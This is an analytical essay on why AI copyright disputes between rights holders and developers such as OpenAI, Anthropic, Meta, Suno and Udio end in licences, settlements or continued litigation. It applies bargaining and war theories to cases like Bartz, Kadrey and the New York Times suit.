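Discovery should give both sides access to some of this private information. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) finds that in disputes over AI and other automated systems, claimants often have to show why they need access to a system but can't do so without information from inside it. Companies also object that the material is a trade secret, that handing it over would violate users' privacy, or that it would cost too much.

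Cen and colleagues identify seven things the two sides have unequal access to: models, data, documentation, user logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A court order for one may be of little use without another. For example, a publisher that gets a copy of a training dataset still needs engineers and computers to search it. But claimants can sometimes substitute one kind of access for another. A publisher that can't examine a model's weights could learn much of what it needs by sending the model enough questions and studying the logs of what other users asked.

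Their starkest figures come from criminal cases in which defendants wanted the source code of a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24. Copyright claimants have done better, at least in the largest cases.

In the *Times* case, the publishers wanted users' conversations with ChatGPT to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Both sides' experts can now count reproductions in the same sample, although they may still disagree about what qualifies as reproducing an article.

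A separate dispute concerned training datasets that OpenAI had deleted. Law360 reported in November 2025 that a magistrate judge had ordered the company's in-house lawyers to share their internal messages about the datasets. These messages could affect both the chance of winning and the size of an award, because they might show whether OpenAI knew it was infringing. If they show that it knew, the maximum award rises from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

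In *Kadrey*, discovery helped both sides. The authors learned that Meta had downloaded LibGen, and they added a claim that Meta also distributed their books while downloading them. Meta's win on fair use did not end that claim, and Contreras's July summary lists a trial on the remaining issues. But the experts could not get more than 50 tokens of any of the books out of Llama. An author who had hoped to show that the model copied whole chapters would have had to lower their estimate of the chance of winning.

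Cen and colleagues observe that when courts have forced companies to disclose clear flaws in their systems, the parties have often settled, as the models of discovery predict. However, their sample includes only cases where someone fought over access, so it doesn't show how often disclosure leads to settlement in general.

Discovery can show a developer what a publisher has lost, but not how long the publisher will keep paying its lawyers. The *Times* has been suing OpenAI since December 2023, so by now OpenAI can probably tell that the *Times* wasn't bluffing.

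## Why have some signed, some settled and some fought on?

While the *Times* was suing OpenAI, it licensed its journalism to Amazon. Other rights holders and developers have also signed with one company and fought another. If disagreement about value and the chance of winning explains who fights, it should explain these contrasts.

### Counting suits and licences

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024) had 138 US suits by 29 August 2026. This is a broad count because it includes every case filed, even if a court later merges it with another or the claimant drops it, and a few cases that aren't about training, such as Google's suit against SerpApi over data scraping. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026* (Guo, 2026) reports more new suits that month, and Harfield counted eight in November, so the total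 had probably passed 146 by December. Another 27 suits were under way or finished in other countries by February, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026).

Licences are harder to count than lawsuits because only lawsuits create a public record. The University of Glasgow's CREATe Centre has documented 274 licences, according to Hugh Stephens Blog's *Litigation vs. Licensing for AI Training*. Jurcys and Fenwick gave a similar figure of about 280 in April 2026. Rob Kelly lists 99 content licences. Jia and colleagues found 73 publicly announced deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them.

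There are therefore roughly two known licences for every US lawsuit, but this ratio doesn't measure how often bargaining fails. One class action can represent the owners of hundreds of thousands of books, and most owners have neither signed nor sued. A new lawsuit isn't yet a fight in the theory's sense, since the parties can still settle before judgment. On its August map, ChatGPT Is Eating the World marks only four of the 138 suits as wholly or partly settled. Many of the others may settle later, since more than half of the 138 were less than nine months old.

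### The *Bartz* settlement

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. On 23 June 2025 Judge Alsup cleared the training but not the pirated library. On 17 July he certified a class of owners, the first in an AI copyright case. The two sides signed an outline settlement in August, and in September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

Class certification raised the stakes. If the three authors had owned ten eligible books between them, they could have won at most $1.5 million. The class covered 482,460 books, which raised the maximum to $72 billion. Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, to review the certification, but the two sides settled after finishing their written arguments and before the court ruled.

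Under the settlement approved in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training, in return for payment. They kept any claims over its models' output and over anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic didn't get a licence to use the books in future, and it agreed to destroy the pirated files.

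Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. By then owners had claimed their share for 91.3 percent of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites some estimates that put average participation in class actions below 10 percent. Only 350 owners opted out in time, with 1,802 books between them. Some objectors thought the payment was too low, and one asked the judge to make the parties go to trial.

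The most substantial objections came from people outside the class, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). Some had not registered their books in time. They can still sue, but they can't claim statutory damages, so they have much less to threaten Anthropic with.

Anthropic is paying in instalments. AI Law Wiki's *Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists $300 million due by October 2025, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million in September of both 2026 and 2027. If Anthropic has kept to this schedule, 70 percent of the money is now in the fund. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026) reports that authors would receive nothing before the end of 2026, then about 70 percent of their payment, and the rest later.

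### What $1.5 billion says about the parties' estimates

The settlement comes to $3,109 a book before fees and expenses, about four times the usual statutory minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. The table shows the probability of losing at which a trial would have cost Anthropic $1.5 billion on average, excluding legal fees.

| Award per book | Total award | Chance of losing that makes the average $1.5 billion |
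|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | None, since even certain defeat would cost less |
| $3,109 | $1.5 billion | 100% |
| $10,000 | $4.8 billion | 31% |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 10% |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 2% |

If Anthropic had been certain to pay the minimum, as in the first row, it should have refused to pay much more than $362 million. Since it did pay much more, it must have feared a larger award, or paid extra to avoid the risk of one. We can't work out both the odds of losing and the size of the award from the settlement alone, because a 10 percent chance of losing $14.5 billion and a 31 percent chance of losing $4.8 billion both fit.

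The settlement also doesn't show that the two sides agreed on the authors' chance of winning. Suppose both expected an award of $30,000 a book, but the authors put their chance of winning at 5 percent and Anthropic put it at 20 percent. The authors would have accepted anything above about $0.7 billion, and Anthropic would have paid up to $2.9 billion. They would then have settled because each side rated its own chances lower than the other side did.

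Legal costs were too small to explain much of why the two sides settled. The authors' lawyers valued their time at $27 million, including work they still expected to do, and had spent another $3 million on expenses, for a total of 2 percent of the settlement. In the earlier example of a class this size, a third of a percentage point of mutual optimism ruled out a deal. It seems unlikely that two sets of lawyers could forecast a new area of law that precisely.

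Fear of risk probably mattered more. Anthropic risked a judgment that could have bankrupted it. According to the approval order, the authors could have lost and received nothing. Even if they had won, appeals might have taken years, a court might have reduced the award as unconstitutionally large, or Anthropic's finances might have changed.

The settlement therefore fits the theory only after some adjustment. In the basic model, higher stakes make a disagreement more likely to prevent a deal. Certification in July 2025 multiplied the stakes by tens of thousands, which under that model gave reason to expect a trial, but the parties settled by the end of August. A model with strong risk aversion allows for the settlement but, as Landes found, can predict either more or fewer trials when the stakes rise.

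Learning may have helped too. Alsup wrote that each side was "reasonably well informed of the true universe of facts" when it signed. But judges deciding whether to approve a settlement consider how much the lawyers knew, so this comment was partly a step in approving the deal.

The settlement price is also a poor guide to the value of training data, because Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book for copying the pirated collections rather than for what they added to Claude. It stated in the settlement that it had not used them to train any commercially released model.

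### What other owners learned from *Bartz*

The tracker listed 46 US suits on 30 June 2025 and 138 fourteen months later, so owners filed twice as many in those months as in all the years before. In February 2026 it described one new case as using the "ever-popular Shadow Library Strategy" (quoted in Criminal Law Library Blog's *U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v AI Companies*, 2026). The strategy is to sue over how the developer got its copies from shadow libraries, which are pirate libraries, as well as over training.

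The *Bartz* settlement may have encouraged other suits by showing what a piracy claim could be worth. A threat to sue works only if the developer believes the copyright owner would carry it out, and after *Bartz* more owners had claims worth enough to cover a lawyer's fees. This can't be the only reason for the growth in lawsuits, because many of the newer ones are over news, music or YouTube videos.

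### One newspaper and two developers

The *Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, after licence negotiations failed. Kelly thinks it moved quickly because it already had a $100 million deal with Google and knew what its content was worth, according to The Media Copilot. News Corp made a deal with OpenAI a few months later. In May 2025, the *Times* licensed its articles, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon, for use in products such as Alexa and for training Amazon's models. *The Wall Street Journal* put the price at $20 million to $25 million a year.

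This comparison shows that the *Times* does not refuse on principle to let AI companies use its work, so the outcomes must have differed because of the developers or what each was buying.

OpenAI and the *Times* had to put a price on past copying as well as future use, and the price of past copying depends on who would win in court. OpenAI thinks the law already allows it to train on the articles. Amazon and the *Times* could negotiate without a lawsuit to resolve. ChatGPT may also take more readers away from the newspaper than Alexa does, in which case the *Times* would want more from OpenAI for the same articles. Since the talks were private, we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

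According to the theory, knowing what another buyer has paid should make it easier to agree on a price, but in Kelly's account it helped to cause a lawsuit. Both could be right if the *Times* learned more from the Google deal than OpenAI did, or if OpenAI knew the price but thought Google was paying for something different.

During the lawsuit, OpenAI has had to hand over 20 million conversations, and the two sides have exchanged expert reports and internal messages. If private facts had been the main obstacle, these disclosures should have made a settlement easier. Instead, the parties asked Judge Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. The parties' decision to keep litigating after the disclosures fits Yildiz's model of waiting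 to persuade.

The *Times* can also afford to wait. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) says the company reported $4 million in AI litigation costs in its latest results. If that is a typical quarter, a year of litigation costs about $16 million, which is less than Amazon reportedly pays for its licence. The *Times* can therefore cover its lawsuits against other developers with the income from that licence.

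OpenAI has reached deals with other newspapers, including one that sued it. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* dropped its lawsuit in return for a licensing deal, soon after announcing a separate deal with Google. OpenAI also signed deals with India's two largest newspaper groups, reportedly for about $5 million and $3 million a year. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the *Times* before it goes public, perhaps by selling the newspaper's subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT's answers.

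### Three record labels and two developers

In June 2024, Universal, Sony and Warner jointly sued Suno and Udio, whose AI models generate songs from written descriptions. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both developers the following month. Each settlement came with a licence for new products. By August 2026, three of the six disputes between a label and a developer were over.

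| Label | Against Udio | Against Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled | Still suing |
| Warner | Settled | Settled |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

These cases are the closest thing in the field to a controlled comparison. The three labels sued each developer in the same court with the same complaint, so they faced the same judge and much the same evidence. No court had ruled on fair use in either case before the settlements. An argument about the chance of winning would have applied almost equally to all three labels, but Warner settled with Suno and the other two didn't.

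The labels could still have interpreted the same evidence differently, as the students with the motorcycle file did, but it seems at least as likely that they wanted different things. Udio agreed to keep the songs people make inside its own service, where they can't compete on streaming sites. Suno's paying users can take their songs elsewhere. If a label expects to lose more from that than Suno gains, no licence that allows it is worth signing. Universal may have expected losses that large, while Warner may not have.

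The missing prices limit what we can conclude. Suno might have offered Warner better terms, or Warner might have needed the money sooner. Even after settling with one label, Suno still faced nine music copyright cases in three states in late November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (Kim, 2026) reports that music publishers brought most of that month's new AI copyright suits.

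### The news licences of late 2026

In August 2026, media executives said that Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content fair and had no plans to license any. By election night on 3 November, Anthropic had signed a deal with the Associated Press, and Claude was crediting the agency for up-to-date polling figures. Ehsan reports that this was the first time Anthropic had paid a digital news publisher for a licence. Neither side disclosed the price or length of the deal.

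Anthropic could have made its deal with the AP without changing its mind about the law. Copyright doesn't protect a bare fact such as a poll result, so Anthropic was probably paying for speed and reliability, which it would have needed however confident it was about fair use. The AP was also an easy partner because it earns most of its revenue from licensing. At about the same time, a group of Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic.

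Meta provides a stronger test because it had already won a fair use ruling. In the basic model, a developer will pay less for permission as it becomes more confident of winning. But in December 2025, six months after winning *Kadrey*, Meta signed deals with seven publishers, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta later agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year and that its latest partner is Condé Nast.

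Meta may have signed to protect itself against a less favourable judge, but it also has an AI assistant, Muse, whose users ask about news and shopping. An executive at People Inc., another of the seven, described its contract as a "flat access deal", and access to current articles remains valuable even if training on old ones is free.

Meta has paid for news, which it needs fresh every day, but has fought over books that publishers say it already copied. In May 2026, Elsevier and other book publishers sued Meta and Mark Zuckerberg over pirated copies and training, according to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026).

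Several news companies are on both sides of the market.

| Publisher | Has licensed to | Is suing |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Google, Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Brave |
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity, Brave |
| CNN | Meta, Google | Perplexity |
| USA Today Co | Meta | OpenAI |

Brave makes a web browser and search engine, and Perplexity runs an AI search service. USA Today Co's suit and the *Times*'s case against Brave were recent when Tobitt listed them on 2 November. The *Seattle Times*, *Newsday* and more than 30 local newspaper companies had also recently sued OpenAI.

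These publishers clearly will sell at some price, so something specific to the developer must explain each of their lawsuits. The two sides may disagree about the odds of winning, or the publisher may be protecting the price its existing customers pay.

### Do settlements follow rulings and disclosures?

If parties fight because their estimates differ, they should settle more often after a ruling or disclosure that brings those estimates closer together. The evidence from the main cases is mixed.

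| Dispute | New information | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Fair use ruling in June 2025, class certified in July | Outline settlement in August |
| *Kadrey* | Fair use ruling in June 2025 | No settlement, and a trial on other claims |
| *Ross* | Fair use rulings in February 2025 and September 2026 | An appeal, then a request for another hearing |
| *Times* v. OpenAI | 20 million conversations, after Stein upheld the order in January 2026 | Requests for a ruling in September |
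| Labels v. Udio and Suno | No fair use ruling | Three of six disputes settled in late 2025 |

Only one of the three cases with a fair use ruling then settled. The theory can explain this, because new information helps parties settle only if it narrows their disagreement. Alsup's ruling left one main claim, over downloads that Anthropic could hardly deny. Chhabria's ruling gave both sides passages to cite in their favor. But this explanation is easy to give once the outcomes are known. If *Kadrey* had settled and *Bartz* had gone to trial, someone could have argued that Chhabria's ruling warned both sides of the risks, while class certification made the stakes in *Bartz* too high for a deal.

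The music settlements came after the ruling and very large settlement in *Bartz*, a case between other parties, which may have influenced them. But counting them as evidence for learning would apply the prediction too broadly, because any settlement after June 2025 came after the *Bartz* ruling.

A proper test would compare, across all the suits, how often they settled in the months after a ruling or major disclosure with how often they settled in other months. Four known settlements are too few for that. Several more suits ended when the claimant withdrew, which can mean that the parties settled secretly or that the claimant gave up.

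### Is suing a signal?

People on opposite sides of the debate agree that the lawsuits are partly about bargaining. EFF, a digital rights group that thinks training is fair use, calls them "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". Hugh Stephens, who thinks developers should pay, calls litigation the "stick" that makes licensing happen.

A lawsuit can increase an owner's leverage without signaling that the claim is strong. Filing a complaint costs little compared with what the owner might win, and so do three years of legal fees if the award could be in the billions. The expense therefore doesn't separate strong claimants from weak ones, just as the parade didn't in the earlier example.

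Asking a judge to decide the case is better evidence of confidence. If the *Times* loses its claim, it could also lose much of its power to charge other developers for training, so an owner who privately expected to lose would have more reason to settle first. OpenAI has taken the same kind of risk. But if the two sides have different priors, learning that the other is sincerely confident won't make them agree about who is likely to win.

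Owners also have reasons to sue besides sending a message. A lawsuit lets them demand documents about which works the developer copied. US copyright law gives them only three years to bring a claim. Some of the owners who sued in autumn 2026 may have been running out of time to sue over copying that took place in 2023, even if they were still negotiating.

If suing works as a signal, owners who sue should get better terms than similar owners who don't, including from developers they haven't sued. The Amazon deal could be an example, because Amazon had seen the *Times* fight OpenAI for more than a year. But News Corp got about twice as much per year from OpenAI without suing it. The *Times* and News Corp sell different amounts of content, so comparing their prices doesn't show whether suing helped.

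### What would count against the theory?

The theory can fit every outcome so far. If a case settles, the parties' estimates must have been close enough, and if it doesn't, the estimates must have been too far apart. To avoid this circularity, we need evidence of what the parties believed other than whether they settled.

Some evidence of what each side expected may become available. US accounting rules require a company to record a loss from a lawsuit once it considers the loss probable and can estimate it. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI is expected to do so, so investors will see more of these figures. They won't be candid forecasts, because recording a large expected loss would reveal to the opponent how much to ask for. Internal messages that come out in later cases would be better evidence. If they showed that both sides of a long fight had expected about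 the same judgment, and that neither was hiding anything important, disagreement could not explain that fight.

A final appellate ruling on generative AI would be another test of whether disagreement about who would win prevents settlement. It should bring the two sides' estimates of their chances closer together in dozens of cases at once, without changing what the works are worth for training or how much the owners dislike AI. Settlements should then rise most in the cases that depend on the question the court has answered, and much less in those about piracy or the models' output. If they rose equally everywhere, or not at all, the disagreement was probably not what had prevented the parties from settling.

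## Which reasons for fighting have nothing to do with disagreement?

Parties can fight even when they agree about the odds, the award and the costs. Fearon's other two explanations, commitment problems and indivisible goods, don't depend on disagreement. Disputes over training data may also lead to a fight for other reasons. A deal with one owner can change the price of deals with others, there may be too many owners to negotiate with, and the people who decide whether to settle may not want what their clients or shareholders want.

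### Promises that the stronger side would break

Suppose A and B share an income of $100 a year for two years. Either can start a war, which destroys a tenth of the remaining income and gives the winner the rest. A would have a 90 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 percent chance next year, because B is getting stronger. Both sides know all this.

A war this year is worth 0.9 × $180 = $162 to A and $18 to B. Both would prefer a deal that gave A $170 and B $30 over the two years. Since A can't receive more than $100 this year, B would have to hand over $70 next year and keep $30. But by then B could expect 0.7 × $90 = $63 from a war, so it would refuse. A can count on at most $37 next year, so it attacks now because peace is worth at most $137 to it and war is worth $162.

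Fearon points out that a declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not a later attack by its rival. If B could borrow against next year's income and pay A the extra $70 today, there would be no reason for war.

Under the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), fighting breaks out when the amount one side could secure by force rises by more than peace would save. In the example, B's expected payoff from war rises by $45, from $18 to $63, while peace saves $20.

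The same condition covers two other cases Fearon described. If attacking first is a big advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. And giving up something like the Golan Heights makes the other side stronger in the next dispute. Small shifts in power don't have to lead to war. For states that care almost as much about the future as the present, a war that destroys 10 percent of the benefits is worth fighting when the chance of winning would otherwise shift by more than about 11 percentage points.

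Powell thinks that theories based on private information give the wrong account of how the Second World War began in Europe. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the 1930s while they were unsure what Hitler wanted. They went to war after becoming more certain that they couldn't satisfy him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, because each side should know the other well after a few years of fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

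Learning more should help the parties settle if private information is the obstacle, but it may only confirm that a deal wouldn't last if the obstacle is a commitment problem. This difference suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart.

### Can a developer promise restraint?

A court could have enforced B's promise to pay $70 next year. Commitment problems in licensing should therefore arise only when a promise is hard to write into a contract or hard to check.

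Training involves some promises of this kind. Even if a developer deletes its copy of an archive, it can't easily remove what a model has learned from it without retraining. Once the model exists, the archive's owner can no longer threaten to withhold the archive. The developer may also find uses for the model that neither side thought of when they signed.

Suppose that training a research assistant on an archive would earn a developer $6 million and cost the owner $1 million. Using the same model to write competing articles would earn the developer another $2 million and cost the owner another $10 million. Both sides should accept a licence that forbids competing articles, at any fee between $1 million and $6 million. But if the owner couldn't prove a breach, it would expect the developer to write the articles anyway, and so expect to lose $11 million. The developer would gain only $8 million,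 so no fee would satisfy both, even though they agree on every number.

Bargaining power can also shift towards the owner. If a developer builds a product on a short licence, the owner can ask for much more at renewal, because replacing the data may mean training a new model. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and a long licence paid in advance would reduce the risk. In the April 2024 version of his paper, Gans models negotiations between one owner and one developer. When they negotiate, the owner has already paid to create the work but the developer hasn't yet trained its model, so only the owner is exposed to hold-up. Copyright protection helps in this model because it encourages owners to invest in better work.

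If commitment were the main obstacle, talks would tend to fail over audits, permitted uses and deletion, even when the price was acceptable. Deals should be easier to reach for uses that the owner can cut off. The growth of retrieval licences fits this prediction, since a newspaper that isn't paid can withhold tomorrow's articles. Udio's agreement to keep songs inside its own service also makes its promises easier to check. Universal's continuing fight with Suno may therefore be partly a commitment problem.

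### When one licence changes the price of many

While Meta was still considering licences for books, an employee warned colleagues that "if we license one single book", the company couldn't rely on its fair use strategy, according to court documents quoted in Cloudwards' *Meta Used Enormous Database of Pirated Books to Train its AI*. But Hershberger (2025) reports in *Meta Documents Suggest Licensing Books Would Preclude Them From Pirating Them* that another employee had been helping to buy content from a textbook publisher.

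The employee's worry comes from the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the work. If developers already pay for training data, an owner can argue that unlicensed training deprives it of a fee. A licence with one owner could therefore help other owners win in court.

In the earlier $10 million claim, the odds are even and a trial would cost each side $1 million, so the owner should accept anything above $4 million and the developer should pay anything below $6 million. If the developer also faces 20 more claims of the same size, and signing this licence would raise its chance of losing each one by two percentage points, signing would cost it another 20 × $10 million × 0.02 = $4 million on average. The most it would pay for the licence then falls to $2 million, which is below the owner's minimum of $4 million, so no deal is possible.

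Nobody in this example disagrees about the odds. The deal fails because its benefits go partly to 20 owners who aren't in the negotiation. In general, a precedent can rule out a deal between two parties who agree on everything if

(total value of the other claims) × (change in the odds) > c(R) + c(D).

Here anything over one percentage point would be enough. A trial would also affect the other claims, and losing could hurt the developer more than signing a licence would. But the developer might win, and if its estimate of the odds is sound, the effects of winning and losing on those claims should cancel out on average.

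Owners may also worry about precedents. If accepting a low price from one developer would cost a publisher $300,000 in each of ten later negotiations, the lowest price it would accept rises from $4 million to $7 million, which also rules out a deal. Keeping the price secret reduces this problem, which may be one reason most prices are secret.

How much a licence damages a fair use defence depends on the court. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is...*, Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees as market harm. Their rulings don't bind other judges, but they should have made developers less worried that signing licences would weaken their defence. This may help explain why Meta signed with news publishers after winning *Kadrey*, although it also needed fresh news.

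An appeals court ruling that licence fees never count as market harm would be a clearer test. Developers would become more confident of winning, so in the basic model they would offer less and sign fewer training licences. If fear of precedent had been holding them back, they should sign more instead.

### Do large developers license to burden their rivals?

Some developers have signed many licences while arguing in court that they don't need them. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, find this puzzling. They point out that no established market for training licences existed when the first lawsuits began in 2022, and that the defendants are now creating one. Developers may license to avoid being sued, but Lemley and Noti-Victor doubt that this fully explains the licences, because the same companies are fighting dozens of cases in which they could lose far more.

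Large developers may gain from a precedent that raises every developer's costs. OpenAI and a few others trained their early models without paying. If courts later decide that a licensing market exists, new companies will have to pay from the start, which startups can afford much less easily than OpenAI, Google or Meta. Suppose licences cost every developer $50 million a year. A large developer still comes out ahead if that cost keeps out a competitor that would have taken more than $50 million of its annual profit.

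Something similar happened in music streaming. According to Lemley and Noti-Victor, the established services spent almost a decade paying royalties that they arguably didn't owe, and Congress then made the payments compulsory for everyone. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that the law on AI training is uncertain and that a company might sign the same licence without considering its rivals. Lemley has a professional interest in the question, since he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the cases.

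In a 2026 reply, Jing, who investigated the AI industry while at the US Federal Trade Commission, argues that a precedent hurts a startup only if somebody enforces it. Suing four engineers for copyright infringement costs about as much as suing a giant company, but the engineers would probably go bankrupt before paying a large award, and suing them would make a newspaper look like a bully. Jing notes that nearly all the defendants in the AI cases are well funded, and compares them with the firms sued by companies that own patents but make no products. In one study of those patent suits, firms with unusually large cash holdings had roughly double the odds of being sued.

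Startups could still suffer if investors feared a lawsuit that never came. Jing replies that experienced investors know who gets sued. But she goes too far in arguing that only cases against large defendants reach judgment. Thomson Reuters won its case against ROSS, a startup. It had reason to sue even if it collected no damages, because ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw. Jing's argument is stronger for startups that don't compete directly with the owners of their data, though collective licensing could make it cheap enough to sue even those startups.

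Raising rivals' costs is a reason for a developer to sign a license, so it can't explain why a developer fights. But if large developers do license for this reason, their deals are weaker evidence that they agree with data owners about the law or the data's value.

### Too many owners to negotiate with

Gans gives three reasons why negotiating before training may be too expensive. Developers use hundreds of thousands of books or more, they can't easily tell how much each one contributes, and each side may have private information. In his main model, he therefore assumes that the parties don't negotiate, and asks which copyright rule would work best.

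Owners who can forbid training on their work avoid the harm it might cause them, but the developer then has to train without that work. If owners can't forbid it, the developer uses everything and they bear any harm. Gans finds that society is better off without copyright protection in this setting when the content as a whole greatly reduces the cost of training relative to the expected harm to owners.

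A third rule does better still in the model. The developer trains on everything and launches its product. Owners then learn how much revenue they have lost and can sue for lost profits if their losses exceed a set threshold. This gives owners more reason to invest in their work than no protection would, and it gives the developer more reason to invest in training than either of the other rules would. The threshold can be low as long as the developer can afford the payments.

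Here an owner with a large loss sues to recover it. The parties never bargained, so the lawsuit doesn't mean that bargaining failed. Under US law, by contrast, an owner can claim statutory damages without proving any loss.

Lawsuits can also be a cheap way to reach many owners, because a class settlement covers everyone who doesn't opt out, while a licence covers only the owners who sign it. The authors' legal costs in *Bartz* came to about $62 a book. Anthropic had its own legal bills, but negotiating separately over each book would probably have cost much more.

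A deal can also fail because of hold-outs, owners who refuse to sign because they know it can't go ahead without them. In the earlier example, a product worth 100 needed all ten archives. If each owner demanded 15, the demands would total 150, even if every owner knew exactly what the product was worth. Most books don't create this problem, because a developer can replace a stubborn novelist's book with another. But the rights to a single book can create it. Chhabria noted in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that publishers with training rights held them only for particular regions, so a developer releasing a model worldwide might need several signatures for one title.

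Chhabria expected these costs to fall if developers lost on fair use, because publishers would start collecting the necessary rights from their authors. If the number of owners were the main obstacle, companies with large catalogues would license their work and only individual authors would sue. But the *Times*, Universal, Sony and Elsevier have sued too, even though each could license a large collection in one negotiation.

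### Authors who want their work taken out

Some authors may want a developer to stop using their books rather than pay for them. A book is either in the training data or not, so this looks like an indivisible good. Powell argues that indivisibility can't explain a fight by itself. If a court would side with each party half the time, the parties could toss a coin instead and have the same chances without the legal bills. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, so this is another commitment problem.

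Powell's analogy is binding arbitration, which companies use to avoid the cost of going to court. An author and a developer can bind themselves this way, though two states may not be able to. Indivisibility should therefore explain few lawsuits, unless an author wants a public ruling or thinks bargaining over consent is wrong in itself.

Winning in court may not get the book removed, either. Chhabria wrote that a developer who loses on fair use will often have to pay for a licence, and will have to stop only if it can't or won't pay. Besides money, the *Times* lawsuit sought measures to keep models trained on its articles from being available, according to Gans.

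If many authors cared about consent above all, we would expect them to turn down even good offers of money. In *Bartz*, owners opted out for only 0.4 percent of the books, and some of those owners may have wanted a larger payment. But accepting the money didn't require owners to permit future training, so the figure probably understates how many authors would refuse a licence.

### When the people deciding have other interests

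A country's leaders can prefer a war that is bad for the country. In another of Powell's models, two factions compete to run a state. Suppose the faction in power keeps 80 percent of whatever the state has, and the other gets 20 percent. The faction in power has a 50 percent chance of staying there if there is peace, and a 90 percent chance if the state wins a war. If the state loses, both factions get nothing. The two countries are equally likely to win, and fighting destroys a tenth of the disputed good.

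The state as a whole should accept any share above 45 percent, and its opponent would give up as much as 55 percent. But a peaceful share x is worth only 0.5x to the state's leaders, because they may lose power. War is worth about 0.33 to them (0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)), so they will insist on at least 67 percent, which is more than the opponent will give.

Company executives could face a similar choice if shareholders would blame them for an expensive settlement but blame the judge for an expensive loss. Lawyers can also have their own reasons to prefer a settlement or a trial. Suppose a lawyer takes a third of whatever the client recovers and pays the $1 million cost of a trial. If the expected judgment is $5 million, the lawyer gains from any settlement above $2 million, while the client should hold out for more than $5 million. A lawyer who charges by the hour earns money from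 a trial and may advise against a settlement the client ought to accept.

A publisher that keeps half the fee may also want to license a book whose author would rather refuse. Such conflicts between publisher and author may lead to more deals as well as more fights. To separate their effect from that of disagreement, researchers could look for cases that settled soon after the management or the lawyers' pay changed, when neither side had learned anything new about its chances.

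### How much of the fighting could these causes explain?

The large number of owners probably best explains why most of them have no licence. It also helps explain why authors use class actions. It does little to explain fights between large companies that have already negotiated with each other.

Fear of setting a precedent is the strongest alternative to disagreement as an explanation for those fights. A generous settlement with the *Times* could raise the amount OpenAI has to pay the other newspapers suing it, so the two sides might be unable to settle even if they agreed about the odds. OpenAI can hardly be refusing for fear of creating a licensing market, since it has already signed dozens of licences and one more would add little evidence that such a market exists. Precedent explains the record labels' lawsuits less well, because Suno settled with Warner despite having the same reason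 to fear a precedent as it has with Universal and Sony.

Commitment problems probably affect the terms of licences more than they cause lawsuits, because courts can enforce most of what the parties would want to promise. Indivisible demands seem to explain only a few cases. Conflicts of interest could matter in almost any case, but outsiders rarely see how a company reached its decision or how it pays its lawyers.

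Precedent and disagreement are hard to separate as reasons for fighting because both depend on unsettled law. A final appellate ruling on fair use would bring the parties' estimates closer together, but it would also mean that one more licence could no longer affect the odds in other cases. A rise in settlements after the ruling would fit both explanations. Cases in which a developer has only one claimant left and expects no others would be more informative, because the developer's concern about precedent couldn't explain a failure to settle.

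## What would make contracting more likely?

Governments, publishers and researchers have proposed disclosure rules, shared tests of what data is worth, collective bargaining and licences with prices set by law. Each would change a different part of the negotiation. But private information blocks some worthwhile deals whatever bargaining procedure the parties use.

### A limit on voluntary trade

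Suppose licensing an archive would cost its owner between zero and $1 million, and the licence would be worth between zero and $1 million to a developer that won't copy without permission. Every amount is equally likely, and each side knows only its own amount. A licence is worth signing whenever it is worth more to the developer than it costs the owner, which happens half the time.

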